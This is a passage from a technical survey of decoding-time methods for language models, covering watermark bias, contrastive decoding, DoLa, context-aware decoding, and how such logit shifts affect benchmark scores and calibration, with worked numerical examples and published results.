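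*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In translating English into sign-language notation, greedy decoding under a mask scored 0.339 on overlap with a reference translation. Importance sampling, which weights whole texts without resampling along the way, scored 0.302, and sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236. Both sampling methods generated about ten times as much text as greedy decoding. They did better at picking out names in news text, scoring 0.511 and 0.578 respectively against 0.434 for greedy decoding. However, both sampling methods also used additional scores, such as how well the input could be reconstructed from the output, and kept only the top answer, so this was not a test of the plain conditioned distribution.

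Their alternative is to retrain the model on its own valid outputs, using rewards computed from the original model's probabilities. The retrained model scored 0.554 and 0.577 on the two tasks, using no more compute at decoding time than ordinary greedy decoding. Each new grammar requires new training, though, and this training changes the weights whose distribution the other methods try to preserve.

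### Watermarks

A watermark excludes no texts, so a faithful one should preserve the model's original distribution. The simplest design adds a fixed bias to the logits of the tokens that a secret rule favours at each step. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the rule is equally likely to favour either. A bias of 2 changes the first token's probability to 0.985 if the rule favours it and to 0.549 if the rule favours the other. The average is 0.77, lower than the original 0.9. Even when averaged over every possible rule, a fixed bias changes the distribution by moving unequal probabilities closer together.

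Other watermarks leave the logits unchanged and replace the random numbers used in sampling. Ordinary sampling draws a random number between 0 and 1 and might pick Sydney if it is below 0.70, Canberra if it is between 0.70 and 0.90, and Melbourne if it is higher. A watermark can instead compute the number from a secret key, so anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check how closely the text matches them. If all numbers are equally likely across keys, 70% of keys produce Sydney, which matches its probability in ordinary sampling.

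*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) presents an early scheme of this kind and proves that the expected match at each token is proportional to one minus the token's probability. The watermark is therefore easiest to detect where the model was least certain. For example, a token with a probability of 0.20 carries 80 times as much of the signal as one with a probability of 0.99.

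Researchers call such watermarking schemes "distortion-free" because the output distribution matches the model's when averaged over secret keys. *SimpleMark* (2026) shows that this can guarantee little for any one key. Suppose the model gives two outcomes equal probability, and one key always produces the first outcome while another always produces the second. The average over the two keys matches the model's distribution, but the output under either key is completely predictable. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) uses the name "marginally distortion-free" instead, because averaging over keys before measuring distortion hides the distortion that the watermark causes under each key.

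The claim also covers only one request at a time, as *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) makes clear when it distinguishes the claim from undetectability. *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version that always gives the same response to the same prompt if the key is fixed. This doesn't matter to someone who reads a single answer, provided the key was chosen at random. But someone who asks for Australia's capital 100 times to estimate the model's uncertainty would get the same city every time, whereas the unmodified model would name Sydney about 70 times.

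*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) argues that providers have too few keys to avoid reusing them, and finds significant bias in existing schemes when providers reuse keys. It proposes a scheme with less bias, but also shows that any detectable watermark must leave some bias if keys are reused.

### Requirements that no program can check

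All the corrections for constrained text need a rule that software can apply. In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), each requirement is a short program that scores a text. People write some of these programs by hand, and a large model writes others, which people can read and correct. Such programs can check whether a text contains a particular grammatical construction. No such program exists for an aim like "be truthful", because checking it requires the facts that the model may be getting wrong.

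A developer can condition a model's output on a high score from a classifier that rates how truthful a text seems, but this is different from conditioning on truth. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 and false answers a combined 0.8, and the classifier scores the true answer 0.95 and each false one 0.20. Multiplying the probabilities by the scores and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the true answer a probability of 0.54, so even a sampler that matched this distribution exactly would be wrong 46% of the time.

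The strength of the score is also arbitrary, like the penalty for diverging from the reference model in reinforcement learning. If the developer squares the classifier's scores, the true answer gets a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.54. Squaring doesn't change a grammar's scores, which are all 0 or 1, so a grammar defines a single conditioned distribution. The classifier defines a different target distribution for each strength, and the model's own distribution doesn't determine which one is faithful.

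## Whether better scores show that knowledge is better expressed

Most claims that a decoding method brings out a model's knowledge rest on scores from tests with answer keys. These tests can check truth for a few thousand questions, though no program can check it in general. A higher score may mean that the model had learned answers it didn't give by default. The method may also push every answer the same way, towards "yes" for instance, on a test that happens to reward that. Or it may bring in facts from a document or another model. Several research groups have tried to find out which of these explains the gains from contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a weaker model, or of the same model given a corrupted input.

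### Strong model minus weak model

In the standard version, the software runs a strong model and a weak one on the same text and computes

$$z_{\text{contrast}}(v) = z_{\text{strong}}(v) - \frac{1}{T}\,z_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

where a larger *T* subtracts less. The usual explanation is that a weak model has the strong model's faults in a worse form, so subtracting its logits removes them.

Subtraction alone can promote nonsense. Take a *T* of 2 and a token to which the strong model gives a probability of 0.001 and the weak model one in a billion. After the subtraction, this token is 43 times as likely as an answer to which the strong model gives 0.70 and the weak model 0.91. The method therefore adds a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if

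$$P_{\text{strong}}(v) \ge \beta\, \max_u P_{\text{strong}}(u)$$

With β at 0.1 and a top probability of 0.70, the software discards every token below 0.07.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, give the subtraction a more exact meaning. They assume that each token's logit follows a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. If so, and if *T* is above 1, the contrast gives exactly (1 − 1/*T*) times the logits of a hypothetical model of size

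$$s_{\text{hyp}} = \left(\frac{s_{\text{strong}}^{\,T}}{s_{\text{weak}}}\right)^{1/(T-1)}$$

One of their pairs came from the Pythia family, with a strong model of 6.9 billion parameters and a weak one of 70 million. The strong model is about 99 times the size of the weak one. At a *T* of 2, the formula gives a hypothetical model about 99 times the size of the strong one, or 680 billion parameters. At a *T* of 4, it gives only 32 billion.

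Suppose the strong model is the one from the Australian example, and the weak model gives Sydney a higher probability than the strong model does. With a *T* of 2, the contrast works out as follows.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model's logit | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong model's logit | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Strong minus half of weak | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Probability after the contrast | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

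Sydney's lead over Canberra falls from 3.00 in the weak model to 1.26 in the strong one. Extending that line to a model 99 times larger gives a lead of −0.48, which puts Canberra first. A cut-off of 0.1 doesn't change this result, because all three cities pass it.

The same numbers could also describe a question whose clues plainly point to bees, an example from Chang and colleagues, with "bees" in Sydney's column and "invertebrates" in Canberra's. Both models correctly favour "bees", but the strong model is slightly less certain because it gives more probability to "invertebrates", which is also possible. The subtraction then puts "invertebrates" first, a failure that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". The logits are the same in both cases, so the method can't distinguish a popular mistake that larger models are less likely to make from an easy answer that every model gets right.

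On this account, a correct contrastive answer is a prediction of what a larger model would output. Making that prediction is different from uncovering what the strong model had learned, though both may lead to the same answer. The strong model gave Canberra a probability of 0.20, but contrastive decoding prefers it to Sydney because of the difference between two models.

If the account is right, contrast should help less on easier questions, and one comparison supports this. Chang and colleagues measured perplexity, which falls as a model gives the right answer more probability. On science questions from a test called QASC, contrast lowered the strong model's perplexity from 8.13 to 7.74. When they made the questions easier by putting the relevant facts in the prompt, contrast lowered it only from 5.70 to 5.69. They then trained the weak model so that the subtraction would follow a curve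 that levels off, fitted to models of several sizes, instead of a straight line. This version reached a perplexity of 5.02 with the facts in the prompt but had no advantage without them.

Accuracy changed much less. Contrast raised it from 62.1% to 63.3% without the facts and from 85.6% to 86.2% with them. These figures are for the best *T* on each task and include only questions whose right answer was already among the strong model's 20 most probable tokens, so they favour any method that reorders likely answers.

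On this account, a weak model trained on different text will also introduce its own biases in reverse. For example, if it mentions one politician far more often than the strong model does, the subtraction will favour that politician's rival, a preference the strong model never learned.

### Contrasting a model's layers

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, needs no second model. A language model computes in successive layers, and normally only the last produces logits. But applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer gives an early prediction. At every token, DoLa compares the final prediction with those from layers in the second half of the model, picks the layer whose prediction differs most, and subtracts its logits from the final ones (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*). The idea is that later layers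 hold more of the factual knowledge, so the subtraction should amplify what they add.

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference between the predictions by averaging the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two. In base 2, it ranges from 0 to 1.

Both sets of logits come from the same weights and the same input, so DoLa can't add a fact from outside the model. That makes it a cleaner test than subtracting another model's logits. But DoLa can still shift answers in a way that suits a particular benchmark, and if the right answer is already clear in an early layer, as in the bees example, the subtraction lowers its score relative to other answers.

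### A gain from saying "yes"

For models that answer questions about pictures, visual contrastive decoding subtracts the logits that the model gives for a distorted copy:

$$(1+\alpha)\,z(\text{picture}) - \alpha\,z(\text{distorted picture})$$

When the picture is obscured, the model's prediction should depend more on which objects are likely to appear, so subtracting that prediction should suppress objects that aren't there.

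Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested this on a benchmark called POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for half the questions. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B with greedy decoding on two image sets, COCO and GQA. The GQA questions are adversarial, meaning that the absent objects they ask about would fit the scene. The last two rows are calculated from the first two. All figures are percentages.

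| | COCO, unmodified | COCO, contrast | GQA, unmodified | GQA, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 87.1 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| "Yes" answers | 39.2 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Present objects it found | 76.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Absent objects it reported | 2.1 | 7.8 | 23.1 | 35.3 |

The figures in the last row rose on both sets, though a method that reduces hallucination should lower them. On COCO the figure nearly quadrupled while accuracy went up. The unmodified model answered "yes" too seldom on COCO, so pushing it towards "yes" gained more right answers than it lost. On GQA the model already answered "yes" too often, so the same push did harm.

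The push towards "yes" comes from the distorted pictures. On COCO, LLaVA said "yes" to only 28.2% of questions about them, because noise hides objects more than it makes them appear. Subtracting predictions that lean towards "no" makes "yes" more likely. In one example, the model wrongly reported four uncut fruits in a picture. Its count fell to three, two and then zero as the noise increased, and the answer after subtraction was still four.

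To test this explanation, Yin and colleagues tried two controls that don't use distorted pictures. The first added a request to the prompt to answer "yes" if possible. The second changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, which under greedy decoding has the same effect as adding a constant to the logit of "yes". On the COCO questions, the first control scored 87.6% and the second scored 89.6%, a point above contrastive decoding. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, both controls beat contrastive decoding. The second control also lowered accuracy on adversarial GQA, to 76.4%, as contrastive decoding had.

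The other artefact appears when the model samples its answers. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.912 and "yes" 0.088. Sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. A plausibility cut-off of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.1 times the top probability, or 0.0912, which removes "yes" and makes the answer right every time. Greedy decoding would have done the same. A study that compares contrast plus a cut-off with plain sampling therefore attributes to the contrast a gain that greedy decoding alone would have produced.

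Yin and colleagues measured this by applying the cut-off without any contrast. On adversarial GQA, the cut-off alone raised LLaVA 7B's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%, and the full method reached 76.4%. They conclude that the cut-off accounts for nearly all the gain under sampling, but their COCO results don't support that. On COCO, the cut-off alone raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.4%, while the full method reached 87.8%. The push towards "yes" probably explains much of the remaining difference, since the share of "yes" answers rose from 39.8% to 46.4%.

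Neither artefact raises scores in the same way when a model describes pictures freely. With greedy decoding, contrast raised the share of captions that mention an absent object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Errors that contrast can correct

The audio results are more favourable. Lin and colleagues tested four contrastive methods on three models that answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Of the two methods that did best, one subtracts the logits the model produces without the recording, and the other subtracts those it produces for a noisy copy. The baseline was greedy decoding, so the cut-off couldn't produce a gain in the way it did under sampling.

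SAKURA covers animal sounds, languages, and speakers' emotions and gender. MMAU covers speech, sound and music, and MMAR requires harder reasoning about mixed recordings. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| | Unmodified | Without recording | Noisy recording | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 45.1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
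| DeSTA2.5-Audio, SAKURA | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 70.8 |

The models made different kinds of errors. About two-thirds of Qwen's were either claims that there was no recording, or guesses and refusals. Contrast corrected 41.2% of the first group and 34.2% of the second, but only 22.8% of Qwen's wrong answers that came with reasons and 19.1% of those stated without any. Most of DeSTA's errors came with reasons, while almost all of Audio Flamingo's were stated without any, and contrast corrected about 18% of these.

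Much of the difference seems to come from the opening word. Without the recording, Qwen was likely to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry", so subtracting the logits from that condition made those openings less likely. Among answers that would have denied hearing anything, 56.0% became correct when the subtraction changed the first token, and 10.5% when it did not. For reasoned errors, the figures were almost equal, at 23.6% and 22.6%.

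This is some of the better evidence that contrast can bring out knowledge. Qwen had received the recording, and nothing in the subtracted logits identified the speaker. But a model that stops refusing and picks at random will sometimes be right, so the results should be compared with chance. On questions about a speaker's gender, contrast corrected 70.7% of the false claims that there was no recording and 62.9% of the guesses and refusals. Random choice between two answers would have corrected about half, so at least some of the improvement probably came from information in the recording. Testing a fixed penalty on "Hmm" and "Sorry" would show whether the contrast was necessary.

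### Overriding what the model learned

Context-aware decoding, which amplifies the difference that a document makes to the model's predictions, has a different aim: to keep the model from ignoring a document that contradicts what it learned. The served distribution is

$$P_{\text{served}}(v) \propto P(v \mid \text{doc})\left[\frac{P(v \mid \text{doc})}{P(v \mid \text{no doc})}\right]^{\alpha}$$

Researchers who work on this problem call an answer faithful when it agrees with the document. When the document contradicts what the model learned, a faithful answer in this sense follows the document instead.

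*ADACAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when there is no conflict. It gave Llama 3 70B two sets of questions with documents, one in which a different name replaces the right answer in each document, and one in which the document contains the answer that the model gives unaided. It compared a fixed α of 1 with two adaptive methods, AdaCAD, which it introduced, and COIECD, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) later ran a third adaptive method on the same questions. The figures are percentages of answers that match the document.

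| | Document contradicts the model | Document agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no shift | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| COIECD | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| CoCoA | 80.8 | 86.6 |

In the first column, answers score well for matching documents that make false claims about the world. A higher score there shows that the model follows the documents more closely, but it can't show that the model expresses its knowledge better.

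The second column falls from 88.2% to 64.0%, even though a document that repeats what the model knows should leave little to amplify. This can happen because the method boosts whatever the document makes *more* likely, and an answer that was already likely has little room to rise. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.90 without the document and 0.85 with it, while some irrelevant detail from the document goes from 0.001 to 0.05. With α at 1, the detail ends at 0.73 and the right answer at 0.24. This is another case of obvious blindness, with the run without the document acting as the weak model. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question was how many steps the CN Tower has, and context-aware decoding answered with the name of a man who had climbed them quickly.

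### Varying the strength

AdaCAD sets α at each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document. In the example just given, α is about 0.02, and the probability of the right answer stays at 0.85. On the test questions, the highest α in an answer averaged 0.45 when the document and the model conflicted and 0.28 when they agreed.

Wang and colleagues report that AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by 2.4 points on average, across four models and six sets of questions. One of those sets uses documents with swapped answers. Without that set, Llama 3 8B averaged 62.6% with AdaCAD, 62.9% with greedy decoding, and 59.2% with a fixed α tuned separately for each set. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 68.4% with AdaCAD and 68.6% with greedy decoding. For the other two models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, AdaCAD was about 0.7 points ahead. On ordinary documents,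 then, AdaCAD avoided most of the harm of a fixed α but did only about as well as greedy decoding.

For each candidate token, COIECD compares the token's surprise, given the document, with the entropy of the prediction without the document. If the two are far apart, it treats the token as a sign of conflict. When α is 1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, their formulas leave tokens that show no conflict with the score they have with the document and give the others the full context-aware score.

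They tested this on real documents and sorted the questions by whether the document conflicted with what the model knew. For Llama 2 13B on questions that people had typed into a search engine, plain context-aware decoding raised accuracy from 38.5% to 40.5% where there was a conflict, but lowered it from 73.1% to 67.5% where there was none. COIECD scored 39.9% where there was a conflict and 72.4% where there was none. When the documents came from an automatic search and were often unhelpful, even the gain on conflicting questions disappeared. Greedy decoding scored 16.80%, context-aware decoding 16.23% and COIECD 16.84%.

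CoCoA has the best figures of the four methods in the table that shift the logits, but they are hard to reconcile with its published formula:

$$q(v) \propto P(v \mid \text{no doc})^{1-\lambda}\,P(v \mid \text{doc})^{\lambda}$$

λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the two predictions differ, how much the document reduces entropy, and how far the top token leads the next. When λ is 1, this is ordinary decoding with the document, and lower values mix in more of what the model learned. If the learned answer is the most probable both with and without the document, it is also the most probable in every blend of the two, so the formula can't correct that error. Yet Khandelwal and colleagues report that with Llama 3 8B even an equal blend raised accuracy on the swapped documents from 47.8% to 62.5%. The printed rule also lowers λ as conflict grows, although the accompanying text describes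 the opposite. The experiments may have used a different formula, so until someone reproduces them, they are weak evidence for the printed one.

### Which gains count as better expression

A gain probably comes from a bias that happens to suit the test if most of the changed answers move in one direction, if the gain becomes a loss when the test has a different balance of answers, or if a crude control also achieves it. Visual contrastive decoding on POPE shows all three signs. A gain is better explained by imported information when the shift helps with facts that only its source contains, as with the swapped documents or the news articles that raised GPT-3.5's score under proxy-tuning.

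Better scores are the strongest evidence that a model is expressing its knowledge better when the source of the shift couldn't have supplied the answers and the corrections exceed what chance or a fixed push would produce. Qwen's answers about speakers' gender partly meet this standard, as does the steered Llama model's score on academic questions, which was 24 points above its small expert's. Neither result directly shows that the model already had the facts it stated. To show that, researchers would have to find the same facts in the model by another method, such as a probe, before applying the shift.

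A bias that happens to raise a model's score can still reveal something the model learned. The rule that turned close calls into "yes" contains no information about any picture, so when it raised the score on COCO by 2.5 points, the information about which pictures contained the object came from LLaVA's own probabilities. LLaVA had often given "yes", the right answer, nearly half the probability but answered "no". But the same rule lowered the score on adversarial GQA by 4.5 points. It brought out both the model's knowledge of objects that were present and its tendency to report objects that weren't.

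## What happens to the calibration of the model's probabilities

A logit shift can miscalibrate a model's probabilities without changing any of its answers on a test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70, and 70 of its answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. The software then adds 2 to the logit of whichever answer the model prefers. Greedy decoding still produces the same 100 answers, 70 of them right. But the odds on each preferred answer rise from 7:3 to about 17:1, a probability of 0.945. Confidence now exceeds accuracy by 24.5 percentage points, so the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.245.

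A shift can also correct calibration. If the model had started with a confidence of 0.90 and the same 70 right answers, its calibration error would have been 0.20. Subtracting 1.35 from the preferred answer's logit would lower its confidence to 0.70 and the error to zero, again without changing any answer.

Most real shifts don't consistently favor the answer the model already prefers. Suppose the model prefers "yes" on 50 of the questions and "no" on the other 50, with 35 right in each half, and the software adds 2 to the logit of "yes" every time. In the first half, confidence rises to 0.945. In the second half, the answer flips to "yes" with a probability of 0.76, and only 15 answers are right. Overall accuracy falls to 50%, and the calibration error rises to 0.35.

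Accuracy scores can't show a change in confidence when the answers stay the same. *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.25 to 5 on several two-way classification tasks. The error rate on each task stayed exactly the same, but the model's probabilities gave very different estimates of how hard the task was. The estimated lowest error that any classifier could achieve varied by a factor of 56 to 980.

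Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report a similar case with a language model. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, a form of activation steering meant to improve truthfulness barely changed DeepSeek 7B Chat's accuracy (55.6%, compared with 55.7% without steering), while its calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.166. The average negative log probability of the right answer also got worse, but the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between probability and outcome, improved.

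### Ranking answers by uncertainty

Probabilities can also help a user decide which answers to check or discard. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared how well they serve this purpose under nine decoding methods. The tasks were trivia questions (TriviaQA), one-sentence news summaries (XSum), German-to-English translation (WMT19) and 164 programming problems (HumanEval). The main models were Llama 2 7B Chat, a version of Llama 3 8B trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Zephyr 7B. Further tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters.

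Hashimoto and colleagues computed two uncertainty scores for each output: the surprise of the whole text and the average entropy of its tokens. They judged the scores by the prediction–rejection ratio. This involves discarding the most uncertain outputs first, tracking the average quality of the rest, and comparing the area under that curve with the area from discarding the worst outputs first. They multiplied the ratio by 100, so a perfect ranking scores 100. Some of their results are negative, which a plain ratio of the two areas couldn't be. Presumably their software first subtracts the area for a random order from both, so a random ranking would score 0.

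This ratio measures ranking, not calibration. If a model gives some answers a probability of 0.90 and others 0.60, adding 2 to each preferred answer's logit raises these to 0.985 and 0.917. The order stays the same, so the ratio does too, even though the model may now be badly overconfident.

The table gives the ratios for ranking by the surprise of the whole text. For translation, the quality measure is AlignScore, which rates factual consistency. Contrastive decoding subtracts the logits of a smaller model, and DoLa subtracts those of an earlier layer. Contrastive search picks from the most probable tokens without subtracting logits. It weighs each token's probability against its similarity to earlier tokens, which reduces repetition.

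| | Greedy | Contrastive search | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trivia | 62.97 | 63.73 | 15.97 | 61.15 |
| Llama 2 7B, translation | 19.02 | 19.58 | 50.39 | 16.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 20.80 | 16.89 | 17.81 | 20.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, translation | 20.49 | 19.56 | −34.46 | 21.13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trivia | 71.44 | 71.63 | −9.90 | 65.00 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, translation | 27.83 | 27.35 | −19.60 | 25.84 |

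Contrastive decoding had by far the largest effects, in both directions. Llama 2's two results may differ partly because of the strength of the subtraction, which Hashimoto and colleagues chose separately for each task. On trivia, they weighted Llama's logits by 0.3 and the small model's by −0.7, so the small model counted for more. On translation, the weights were 0.9 and −0.1. But strength can't fully explain the difference, because Qwen's ratio on trivia fell below zero even with the milder weights.

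The gain on translation came with a drop in quality. Contrastive decoding lowered the average AlignScore of Llama 2's translations from 77.68 to 62.33, and a larger share of bad translations may have made the bad ones easier to pick out.

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average, but its lead is small. Averaged over all tasks and measures of quality, it scored 24.0 for Llama 3 against 23.6 for greedy decoding, and 31.4 for Zephyr against 30.5. The published averages for Llama 2 don't match the results they summarise; when recomputed, they are 24.5 for contrastive search and 24.6 for greedy decoding. Small differences are expected because contrastive search changes the choice of token but keeps the model's original probabilities.

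DoLa made the models more confident. On trivia, the average entropy per token fell from 0.13 to 0.05 nats for Llama 2 and from 0.80 to 0.41 for Llama 3, while the quality of the answers barely changed. Hashimoto and colleagues call the resulting scores overconfident, but they didn't measure calibration error, so we can't tell from their figures whether the models ended up overconfident or had been underconfident before.

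The results also depended on training. Beam search ranked outputs better in more cases when Llama 3 8B had only been instruction-tuned than after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowered the ratio on trivia but tended to raise it on translation. A version trained by direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al.) improved in fewer cases, but it came from a different project, so the training method may not be the only reason.

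Contrastive decoding uses an anti-expert but no expert, and no published study appears to have measured calibration error directly when both are used. Hayase and colleagues judged their steered Llama by its task scores, so its 59.5% on academic questions doesn't show whether its probabilities were accurate or badly inflated. Double counting is a reason to expect overconfidence, but the size of the effect is unknown.

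### Uncertainty over long texts

A long text usually has no single right answer, so its calibration needs another definition. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's average surprise at its own text with its average surprise at human text, known as its log loss. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[-\log P(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[-\log P(y)]$$

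Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. The models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but their entropy on their own text kept rising. So even without changes at decoding time, the models' probabilities are poorly calibrated over long texts.

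This happens because a model is trained to predict the next token of human text but is used to continue its own text, where each small error becomes part of the input for the next step. Cao and colleagues cite a worst-case bound. If a model's divergence from human text is ε, its entropy at step *t* can differ from its log loss by up to ε + √(ε*t*). With an ε of 0.01 nats, the difference can reach 0.11 nats at the first token and about 1 nat at the hundredth.

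Larger models didn't do much better on ordinary text. Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which any token that appeared only once in training derails the text. The chance of generating such a token is proportional to

$$m^{1/a - 1}$$

where *m* is the amount of training data and *a* describes how quickly frequencies fall from common tokens to rare ones. For code, *a* is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data cuts the chance tenfold. For ordinary text, *a* is close to 1, and more data hardly helps because there are always more rare tokens to meet. The measurements roughly agreed. Calibration error fell with model size at an exponent of about −0.3 for code and −0.05 for text. Even at −0.10, a tenfold reduction would take ten billion times as much data.

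The usual remedies reduce entropy but make the model worse at predicting what people write. Suppose people complete the sentence about Australia's capital with Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne in the same proportions as the model, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The model's entropy and log loss are then both 0.80 nats. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.35 and raises the log loss to 0.99, because the model now gives too little probability to Canberra and Melbourne. Top_p at 0.8 removes Melbourne, which makes the log loss infinite. When entropy is initially too high, lowering the temperature can make it match the log loss, but the log loss still rises. Cao and colleagues found the same trade-off with instruction tuning, which left the largest models with too little entropy.

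They prove that a logit shift could avoid this trade-off in principle. Their procedure gives each token *v* at step *t* the probability

$$P'(v) \propto \exp\big\{(1+\alpha_t)\log P(v) - \alpha_t\, H_{\text{future}}(v)\big\}$$

where *H*_future(*v*) is the entropy of the rest of the text if the software picks *v*. When α is positive, the shift favours tokens that the model already considers likely and penalises those that would leave it uncertain about what comes next. The procedure works backwards from the last token and chooses each α to minimise log loss on human text. If the predictions of future entropy are accurate, the resulting model is close to entropy calibrated, and its log loss is no higher than before.

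Cao and colleagues call this impractical because it would take a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary. Ahmed and Singh make a similar shift practical by looking a limited number of tokens ahead and estimating the entropy only for the few tokens that might be chosen. They report that their method brings the entropy of generated text closer to that of real text than top_p and similar methods do.

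Entropy calibration concerns whether a model's text resembles human text, not whether it is true. A model that repeats a popular misconception as often as people do could fully meet the definition.

### Corrections fitted to right answers

Some interventions aim to improve calibration directly, using questions whose answers are known. Miao and colleagues' method, CORAL, uses a probe to read the model's internal activity, then corrects the probabilities of the answer options. They describe the method as steering, but it acts on the output and leaves the internal activity unchanged.

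For each option, the probe predicts the correction that the model's probability *p* needs, which is ideally 1 − *p* for a right answer and −*p* for a wrong one. In the Australian example, the ideal corrections are −0.70 for Sydney, +0.80 for Canberra and −0.10 for Melbourne. A probe might predict only half of each. Adding these smaller corrections gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05, the same result as raising Canberra's logit by 1.79 and leaving the other two unchanged. If a correction makes a probability negative, the software sets it to zero and rescales the rest.

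Miao and colleagues trained their probes on 8,000 to 10,000 questions and tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B. The last three tests cover science, everyday situations and mathematics, and none of their questions were in the probe's training data.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
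|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% | 64.2% | 0.185 | 0.033 |
| RACE | 61.4% | 74.9% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% | 73.5% | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% | 82.4% | 0.329 | 0.031 |
| Math-MC | 44.9% | 45.7% | 0.202 | 0.032 |

On RACE, accuracy rose by 13.5 points and calibration hardly changed, while on HellaSwag the calibration error fell by 90% and accuracy rose by about a point. The gains in accuracy on new tests suggest that the models' internal activity held information about the right answers that wasn't reflected in their default probabilities. The gains in calibration may have a simpler explanation, since a better temperature might have achieved much of the improvement where the answers barely changed. Miao and colleagues don't list temperature scaling among the methods they compared. CORAL needs labelled questions, and they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

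Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, need no access to the model's internal activity. They draw 20 answers to each question and sort them into a small set of outcomes, such as ratings from 0 to 4. The share of answers in each outcome gives an estimated distribution *p*, which they correct with

$$p' = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

Here *b* shifts each outcome's logit by a constant, and the matrix *W* lets the probability of one outcome affect the score of another. They fit both *b* and *W* to questions with known answers, then return the outcome with the lowest expected loss under *p*′. They show that, with an ideal correction, no other rule that uses only the original distribution *p* can do better on average.

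With Gemma 3 12B, this raised accuracy from 68.6% under greedy decoding to 74.4% on a test of deciding whether to call a tool, ask for more information or abstain. It lowered the average error from 1.00 to 0.65 on ratings of how similar two sentences are. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 80.1% to 89.7%. This is surprising because the letters A to D mean something different in every question, so a single correction for all questions could mainly fix general habits, such as a preference for certain letters.

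Temperature scaling reduced the error far less than the full correction did. With Qwen3 30B, the error on the similarity ratings was 1.18 without correction, 1.18 with temperature scaling, and 0.67 with the full correction. The model's main fault on this task was therefore a bias toward the wrong ratings rather than general overconfidence.

In another task, the model had to answer or abstain, and a wrong answer was penalized more than an abstention. After the correction, the probability of answering passed the required 0.25 only if it had originally been about 0.7 or more. Subtracting a constant of about 1.95 from the logit for answering would have the same effect, and this is almost exactly the reverse of the shift in the 100-question example.

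Tomov and colleagues also found that expected calibration error was mostly unrelated to how much a model gained from having its probabilities corrected. Their own measure, the extra loss caused by acting on uncorrected probabilities, predicted the gains well. They stress that calibration describes averages over many questions and doesn't help decide which individual answers to reject. The ranking that Hashimoto and colleagues measured is separate from calibration, and a decoding method can improve one without improving the other.

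Corrections like these make the probabilities better evidence about the right answer but worse evidence about the unmodified model. In one rating task, the corrected system effectively never gave the top rating of 4, because when the model chose 4, a rating of 3 did better on average. Anyone who wants to know how the model itself rated a text has to look at the uncorrected distribution.

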